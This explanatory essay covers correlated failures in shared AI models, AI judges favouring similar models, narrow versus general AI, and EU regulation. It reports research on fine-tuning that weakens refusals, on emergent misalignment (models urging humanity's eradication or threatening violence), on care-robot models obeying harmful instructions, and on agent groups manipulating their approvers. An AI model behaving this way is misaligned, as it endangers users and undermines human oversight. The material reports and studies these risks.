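Suppose ten utilities each have a detector that misses a certain kind of contamination 5% of the time, and the contamination reaches all ten. On average, 0.5 utilities miss it (10 × 0.05), whether their detectors are unrelated or all copies of the same one.

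| | Ten unrelated detectors | Ten copies of one detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one utility misses it | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

If the ten utilities use unrelated detectors, at least one is far more likely to miss the contamination, but its neighbours can then warn it and send drinking water. If all ten share a detector that misses it, nobody raises the alarm. Sharing a detector is therefore worse if ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of one.

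The figure of one in ten trillion assumes that the detectors fail completely independently, which is unrealistic. Suppose 1% of contaminations involve a chemical that was missing from every detector's training data, so all ten miss it, and each detector independently misses about 4% of the rest. Each one still misses about 5% overall, but because of the shared blind spot, the chance that all ten miss is now 1%, about a hundred billion times as high.

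Language models show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Each model got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to get fewer than one of the same pairs wrong, but they all got 51 wrong.

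### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that the other firm can also use, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

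A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Hiring one of three candidates is worth 10, and hiring either of the others is worth nothing. A ranking puts the good candidate first or, by mistake, last. Each firm's own evaluator makes this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's, and the algorithm makes it 10% of the time. The table shows a firm's average gain.

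| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| The algorithm | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it. Each then averages 4.5, less than the 4.8 it would average if neither did. When the firms use separate evaluators, the second usually finds the good candidate if the first overlooks her, so both miss her only 4% of the time. That rises to 10% when they share the algorithm, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. Sharing the algorithm would be better for the two firms together only if it erred less than 4% of the time.

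Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. One standard model of ranking errors always meets both conditions, but under another, sharing makes no difference. The losses in their calculated examples were small, about 4% with two firms and 0.2% with three.

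Losses can be larger, but there is a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg) proves that firms choosing selfishly together still get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. The result holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Systematically biased advice can break this guarantee. The proof also assumes that no hire has negative value, but a bad employee can cost more than they produce.

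The theorem doesn't apply directly to utilities, because they don't compete over contaminations the way firms compete for candidates. But they could also lose the benefit of a second, independent check, and no single utility would have much reason to pay for one.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Shared systems can also concentrate failures on particular people. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio is 20.

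To study the effect of shared data, researchers trained models to make several predictions about people, such as whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on a separate sample of the same size. Accuracy was almost identical, but the models with shared data were usually more likely to fail the same individuals. The effect was weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

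Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same faces more often than models built on CLIP, a base model trained on a very large collection of pictures and text. The researchers suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Models also had more failures in common when developers froze the base weights and trained only a small final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

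Kim and colleagues later simulated a job market in which 20 language models scored 60 real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each firm had ranked applicants independently at random.

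The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Firms then did best with the newest models, even though these made more similar errors than a random selection of models. They did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. But under a shared model, applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose. People with less time to apply were also at less of a disadvantage, because applying to 30 firms instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random.

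### Flaws inherited from a base model

A flaw in a base model could reach every product built on it. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised models' agreement on errors by about eight percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, other things being equal. A Llama model that can interpret images gave the same wrong answer as the text-only model it was based on for 97% of the questions both got wrong.

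These results don't trace a particular flaw from a base model into its descendants, and models can share an architecture without sharing weights. But the 97% figure suggests that adding a new ability can leave nearly all the old errors in place. A company that fine-tunes a model for crop advice should therefore test it for the base model's known errors as well as for mistakes about crops. The celebrity experiment suggests that full fine-tuning may remove some inherited errors, but the company can't assume it will.

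### Models that check other models

An organisation could try to catch these errors by having a second model check the first. Developers already use language models to grade answers, choose training examples and monitor other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

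They measured similarity as agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce by chance. For instance, two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, they score 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how confident each model was.

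Nine AI judges then marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One of them, an Alibaba Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against the Llama's 51%). Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

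The problem persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

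n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges, which gives 1.4 for these three. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.2 by the same formula, and their majority vote was no better than the best single model. However many similar judges a company adds, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 in Kohli's case.

In medicine, this could hide dangerous mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model may give high marks to flawed clinical text from another GPT model because neither detects the error. Using a judge from a different company helps less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

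### Faults that reached many users

Three overlapping faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one of them began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

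Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and had finished on all platforms by 18 September. Customers who used the same model through Amazon or Google were much less affected, so services that share a model's weights don't always have the same faults. At most 0.18% of requests were misrouted on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's.

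The software around a model can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who connected to the model directly. On 29 May 2026, a single service that distributed requests ran short of memory and disrupted OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud in several regions for more than seven hours, according to Azure's status history (2026).

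On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about an hour and a half of one another. Their owners fixed the problems in two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, blamed a failure at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that rent computing there. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while some people suspected that users of the other two services had overloaded ChatGPT, but nobody has established a common cause.

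Using several suppliers gave limited protection that day. Cursor, whose coding tool offers models from several companies, blamed its own problems on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. A utility that wants a reliable backup needs to know which models and which data centres its suppliers use.

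An outage is obvious, so staff can switch to another method. The 2025 faults were more like the missed contamination, because the model kept answering and users had to notice for themselves that the answers had got worse.

### Testing and fixing one model for everyone

A shared model can still be the safer choice if it is accurate enough. Suppose its developer can afford better data, and it misses the contamination only 1% of the time. The average number of utilities that miss it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. When the shared model fails, all ten utilities miss the contamination together, but it does more harm overall only if a failure at all ten is worse than about 50 separate failures. That might be true of a poison that kills within hours, but probably not of a chemical that is harmful only after years.

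A supplier can also fix a shared flaw for all its customers at once. When Anthropic corrected its routing, its customers didn't have to diagnose the fault or write a fix. If ten utilities had ten different detectors, each utility would have to find and fix the flaws in its own, and a small utility may have nobody who can. If they all used the same model, a report of contamination missed at one utility could protect the other nine, provided the supplier collects such reports and acts on them.

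Regulation could be simpler too. Since three suppliers receive most of what companies spend on language models, a regulator could examine those suppliers' models far more thoroughly than it could examine thousands of separate products. The regulator would still need to check how organisations use the models, because testing a model alone wouldn't reveal that a utility had connected it to the wrong sensor.

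However, a bad update can spread as easily as a good one. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups of users first, but this didn't catch the 2025 faults. A supplier of leak or contamination detectors could reduce this risk by leaving some utilities on the previous version for a few weeks, so that a new fault wouldn't affect all of them at once.

### Power over a shared model

A supplier that can correct every customer's model can also change it for other reasons. The supplier could raise prices, steer farmers towards a partner's seeds, or make the model avoid a subject at a government's demand. An intruder who gained control of the model could do similar things. Customers might not notice a subtle change for a long time, given that Anthropic needed weeks to trace accidental faults in its own service.

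Governments could become dependent as well. If one model answered a country's farm advice line, helped run its utilities and kept its older people company, a regulator could hardly threaten to suspend it. Economies of scale may further strengthen the largest suppliers.

Competition gives customers some protection because they can change their main language-model supplier, as many companies did between 2023 and 2025. But the suppliers depend on one another. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, whose Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge how likely another joint failure is when suppliers don't explain the last one.

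An organisation can avoid some of this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw or secretly alter its copy. The organisation then has to install fixes itself, and may keep using a version with a known flaw.

### Keeping variety on purpose

The simplest way to add variety is to buy a second detector from another supplier and raise the alarm if either detects something. How much this helps depends on how often the two miss the same contaminations. The table shows the effect of adding a second detector to one that misses 5% of contaminations, using two error correlations borrowed from Hossain and colleagues' judging tests: 0.56 for the three leading models, and 0.07 for pairs of one frontier model and one small open-weight model.

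| Second detector | Misses on its own | Error correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good | 5% | 0 | 0.25% |
| Similar and equally good | 5% | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Different but much weaker | 30% | 0.07 | 2.2% |

In this example, the weak but different detector is slightly more useful than the good but similar one, but it would probably raise more false alarms for staff to investigate.

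Adding weak models to a majority vote can make it less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open-weight ones, the panel got 91.5% of one set of comparisons right, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, getting 71.3% right against 68.0%. An organisation should therefore test a mixed panel on its own cases before relying on it.

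Different kinds of models may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two models built specifically to make judgements and found that their errors correlated with those of language models. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one of the two specialised models made confidently. Possible explanations include similar training and overly literal reading of the instructions. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

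Another option is to vary the training. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with only one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why they fail. Sometimes the cause is a random choice made in training, such as the initial weights. If half of all possible training runs would get a case right, ten separate runs on the same data would all get it wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

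More training runs don't help if the data lack the relevant examples. Suppose one contaminant accounts for one in every 1,000 possible records. A random collection of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and all the models trained on that collection may then miss it. With 3,000 records the chance falls to 5%, and with 7,000 to 0.09%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. The same would apply to a small group of creditworthy people missing from the records that several banks share.

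Using different data or measurements therefore seems more valuable than using different brands of model. One utility could train a model on its own contamination records while its neighbour uses a chemical sensor that doesn't rely on a trained model. Weather forecasting provides some encouraging evidence, since the US hybrid of AI and physics-based forecasts beat either kind alone on most measures.

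Keeping this variety can leave one organisation worse off. In the hiring example, a firm that kept its own evaluator while its rival used the algorithm would average 4.4 instead of 4.5, even though the two firms together would gain 9.8 instead of 9. Similarly, a utility that chose a different detector from its neighbours could end up with a slightly worse one, while the neighbours benefit. A regulator could compensate the utility, or require neighbouring utilities to test their detectors on the same past contaminations and replace one if both miss the same cases.

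## If systems stay specialised: narrow tools, weaker checks and combined abilities

Using separate systems for separate jobs could limit misuse as well as make shared failures rarer. A controller that can only run pumps can't write a fraudulent email or plan a cyberattack, even if somebody steals it. Some researchers therefore hope that specialised AI could provide most of the technology's benefits without its worst dangers. That depends on whether specialised models are unable to do other tasks or are just not used for them.

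### The case for narrow tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from combining three properties in one system. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much supervision. Generality is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence here means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. Aguirre thinks people could not control a system that had all three at a superhuman level. He recommends building "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of the properties and stays under human control.

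His proposed rules get stricter the more strong properties a system has. The developer of a system with one strong property might need a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough. Two strong properties would also require independent audits, and three would also require approval before training. The table applies his definitions to three systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
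|---|---|---|---|
| Pump controller | Strong if it runs the pumps unsupervised | Weak | Strong if it matches a skilled operator |
| Protein-design model | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Eldercare companion running on a frontier model | Strong if it can order medicines or unlock doors by itself | Strong | Strong |

A good pump controller would face more scrutiny than the protein model, even though the protein model might help somebody make a toxin. The number of properties a system has is therefore a rough guide to the harm it could do. Aguirre partly allows for this, because his rules for systems with one strong property also depend on risk and use.

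Another proposal from 2025, called Bounded AI, limits a system's effects instead. A bounded system is capable enough to be useful in one domain, too weak in other ways to cause a catastrophe, and easy to interrupt. The proposal's supporters give AlphaFold as an early example. They judge the whole system, not just the model, because tools can add abilities and filters can remove them. People must also understand the domain well enough to know which effects would be unacceptable. This requirement rules out some uses, such as automating AI safety research.

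Both proposals rest on roughly three premises:

1. A system with these limits can't cause a catastrophe.
2. The limits hold when people use the system.
3. Limited systems are useful enough that people have little reason to remove the limits.

The pump controller does well on all three. Suppose its only inputs are the hour, the tank level to the nearest 1%, and one of 50 levels of demand. There are then 120,000 possible situations (24 × 100 × 50), and engineers can test every one in a simulator. They can also write ordinary code that stops the pumps at a dangerous pressure. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre asks for guarantees of this kind for any autonomous tool, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

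Nobody could test an eldercare companion that thoroughly, because even ten-word messages drawn from 1,000 common words allow 10^30 combinations. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in control of a simulated care robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. According to an AI judge, the models' responses broke medical ethics 54.4% of the time on average. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, so a company that chooses an open-weight model to avoid depending on a supplier may start from a less safe one. Fourteen models fine-tuned for medicine were no safer overall than their general-purpose counterparts.

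### Danger within one domain

The protein-design model challenges the first premise. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had made a drug-discovery model seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. They didn't make any of the molecules, and doing so would have been a separate obstacle. But the model didn't need autonomy or generality to be dangerous, because a person could supply the goal and carry out the plan.

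Supporters of Bounded AI call a domain high-risk when its useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate. Protein design seems to qualify, since a model that can predict how proteins bind to human cells could help design both medicines and toxins. Limits outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, may work better here than limits on the model itself. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. After updates, the software detected most of the redesigned toxins it had missed. A narrow model may still be safer than a general one that can also explain the laboratory work, but narrowness alone doesn't make it safe.

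### Pressure to remove the limits

The third premise has had critics for a decade. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) argues that systems that act on their own will outcompete those that only advise. One reason is speed. If software takes one minute to recommend an action and a person takes nine to approve it, making the software instant saves only one minute, while removing the person saves nine. As AI improves, the person accounts for more of the delay and may catch fewer mistakes.

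Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. It can also choose only to give advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and a care home would worry about whether it has. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents.

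The pressure to add abilities differs between the three systems. The pump controller already acts on its own, and a utility would gain little from making it able to hold a conversation. A laboratory might gain a lot by letting the protein model choose and run its own experiments. The pressure is strongest for the companion, because each added ability, such as booking a taxi or renewing a prescription, makes it more useful to someone who lives alone.

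*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares an economy limited to AI tools with one in which AI agents can replace workers and copy themselves. It estimates that the economy with agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average from 2025 to 2045, though the median difference is 2.6. Giving up agents would be worthwhile only if the benefits left out of the model, such as safety, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

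The result follows largely from the assumptions that the size of the human population limits growth only in the world of tools and that the agents are safe. The estimate is therefore better evidence of the temptation to build agents than of what society would gain from them. A company tempted by higher profits also wouldn't suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

### Groups of narrow systems

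Aguirre suggests combining narrow parts into more capable systems that people can still monitor. But limiting each part doesn't necessarily limit the combined system. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) raises the possibility that a system made entirely of specialised tools could start to behave like an agent. Under the patchwork hypothesis, general ability could also emerge from a combination of narrower systems. The risk seems greater when the parts come from different companies and nobody designed the whole.

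Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for such groups. The examples in the last column apply them to a utility whose agents forecast demand, run pumps and buy electricity.

| Layer | Some of the safeguards | Example at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for interaction | Registered owners, permissions for each role, automatic halts | The forecasting agent can read meter data but can't start a pump |
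| Safety of each agent | A reliable off-switch, resistance to malicious instructions | Staff can stop an agent and every task it has passed on |
| Monitoring | Watching for groups that solve problems no member could | Engineers investigate when two agents suddenly exchange far more messages |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, common standards | The buying agent's owner pays if it causes a shortage |

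Some of the proposals borrow from finance. An agent might have to deposit money before it takes on a risky job, and lose the deposit if it acts negligently. Small charges on messages could discourage agents from flooding one another with requests.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several problems. A highly capable group of agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. Safety checks also add cost and delay, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless buyers pay more for certified safety. And the layers back one another up only if they fail in different ways, which is doubtful if the agents and their AI monitors share a base model.

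### A specialised product with a general model inside

Many specialised products don't meet the definition of narrow. Fine-tuning can leave a base model's other abilities in place, as it did for the materials-science model in *FrontierMat*. An eldercare companion built on a general-purpose model may still be able to write software or explain chemistry, even if its instructions limit it to discussing daily life. Users sometimes find ways around such instructions.

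Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training that taught the base model to refuse dangerous requests. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) describes research by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that a few harmful examples could do this, and that ordinary, harmless data sometimes did too. Later work by Qi suggests this happens because safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If fine-tuning teaches a model to begin every reply in a new way, the model may skip the point where it would have refused.

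The size of the loss varies. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning on medical exam questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, though it also promotes a method for preventing this. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found smaller effects after adapting three small models to healthcare, law and finance. In the two models that had safety training, the share of harmful requests they complied with rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training.

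Paramkusham tried an obvious remedy, mixing examples of safe conversation into the training data, but the share of harmful requests that got through rose by 9.6 percentage points on average. Developers therefore can't assume a safety measure worked without testing the finished model.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. A copy trained on secure code didn't do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

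The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers had picked those questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, which again became misaligned, and on 12 open-weight models. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three others became misaligned in one. They asked one of the affected models to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun.

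The problem usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was learning. But when the models learned to give reckless medical advice, all 12 did worse on the misalignment test, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the skill. The worse results may be partly because the test also included questions about safety and harm, which overlapped with the training. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful.

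In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad data, then tested them on questions about other subjects. They measured the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. A model that misbehaved on 20% of questions before training and 60% afterwards would score (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.5.

The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, but the largest model in the newer study had only 70 billion weights, and most of the study's training data wasn't code. When trained on insecure code alone, its models averaged zero on the original eight questions, which fits the earlier result. They did become more discriminatory, which a company reusing those eight questions could have missed.

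The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging. However, Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, so the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on it. Ministral also lost some general ability, and that loss may explain part of its high score.

In the control runs, models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. A farm-advice company with sound records therefore has little reason to fear emergent misalignment, but an honest developer could still include bad records by accident. Many of the labels Bridgewater bought were wrong, and a companion's developer might use old call transcripts in which staff dismissed real symptoms. These experiments used deliberately bad answers throughout, so they are a poor guide to how much harm a few bad records would do.

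Developers may be able to predict which questions are likely to draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Who checks thousands of small systems

Testing every fine-tuned model requires skill that a small company may not have, and even a careful researcher can make mistakes. Paramkusham's first scoring program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". It didn't recognise the curved apostrophes that one model used, so it counted many refusals as harmful answers. This inflated the model's failure rate several-fold and made its safety training appear to have collapsed.

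Outsiders can't always help, because specialised products can be harder to test than frontier models, as the clinical tools were. A pump controller sold to ten towns may never be independently tested.

Small makers also see fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a controller has a fault that appears once in 1,000 years of operation at one pumping station. If 500 stations use the same controller, the fault will appear about once every two years, and the maker can correct it at all of them. If 50 makers each supply ten stations, and each maker's controller has its own fault of this kind, each maker will see its fault about once a century. The total number of failures is the same at first, but each correction helps only ten stations.

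Local knowledge makes up for some of this. An operator who knows that a tank normally fills overnight will notice when it doesn't, and a farm adviser will notice a recommendation for a pesticide that no nearby shop sells. This works best when people can see the result and know what to expect. It works less well when a power-grid model gives an answer that looks reasonable but breaks a physical limit, or when an AI companion gives bad advice to a user whose dementia prevents them from reporting it.

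### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

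Under the Act, high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, such as systems that monitor water pressure. Makers must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, while the utility must assign competent people to supervise the system. Makers can generally assess their own compliance for these uses, so the law doesn't fully solve the shortage of independent tests.

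These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to a new start date of 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the rules for general-purpose models start 28 months before those for pump controllers.

| System | Rules for general-purpose models | Rules for high-risk uses |
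|---|---|---|
| Pump controller | No | Yes, if it is a safety component |
| Protein-design model | Probably not, because it is too narrow | Usually not, and the Act exempts systems built only for scientific research |
| Eldercare companion | Yes, for the developer of the base model | Only for some functions, such as recognising emotions or acting as certain kinds of medical device |

The protein-design model could therefore fall outside both sets of rules, even though it may be the most dangerous of the three if someone misuses it. Other laws, such as those on biological weapons, would still apply to that person.

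Fine-tuned models can fall into a similar gap. Because EU law treats most fine-tuning as a minor change, a company that fine-tunes a base model usually doesn't take on a model developer's duties. The original developer tests the model before fine-tuning, but if the new use isn't high-risk, the rules for models and high-risk systems may not require anyone to test it again.
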